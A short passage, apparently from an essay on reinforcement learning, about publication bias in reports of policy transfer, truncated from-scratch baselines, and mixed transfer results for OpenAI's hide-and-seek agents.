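Projects that reuse a policy to get a system working have little reason to report the attempt if it fails. The engineers go back to training from scratch, and the paper describes that. Even if transfer made no difference on average, chance would produce a gain in about half the projects, and if only those projects reported the transfer, every published case would be a success. Chance is unlikely to produce gaps as wide as those in Lux or the air-traffic study, so some of the gain there is surely real.

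The run from scratch is also usually secondary. Its purpose is to show that transfer was worthwhile, so there is little incentive to continue it once the gap is obvious. On large Lux maps, every extra episode takes a lot of compute. A team building a game player doesn't need to know exactly when the slower method would have caught up, but that number is needed to convert "ahead after 1M episodes" into a speed-up.

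Projects that set out to measure transfer can get less favorable results. OpenAI fine-tuned its hide-and-seek agents on a fixed set of five tests and reported all five, and pretraining did not help on some of them. The agents had learned through competition to build shelters out of boxes and to get over obstacles with ramps, skills that seem likely to transfer.
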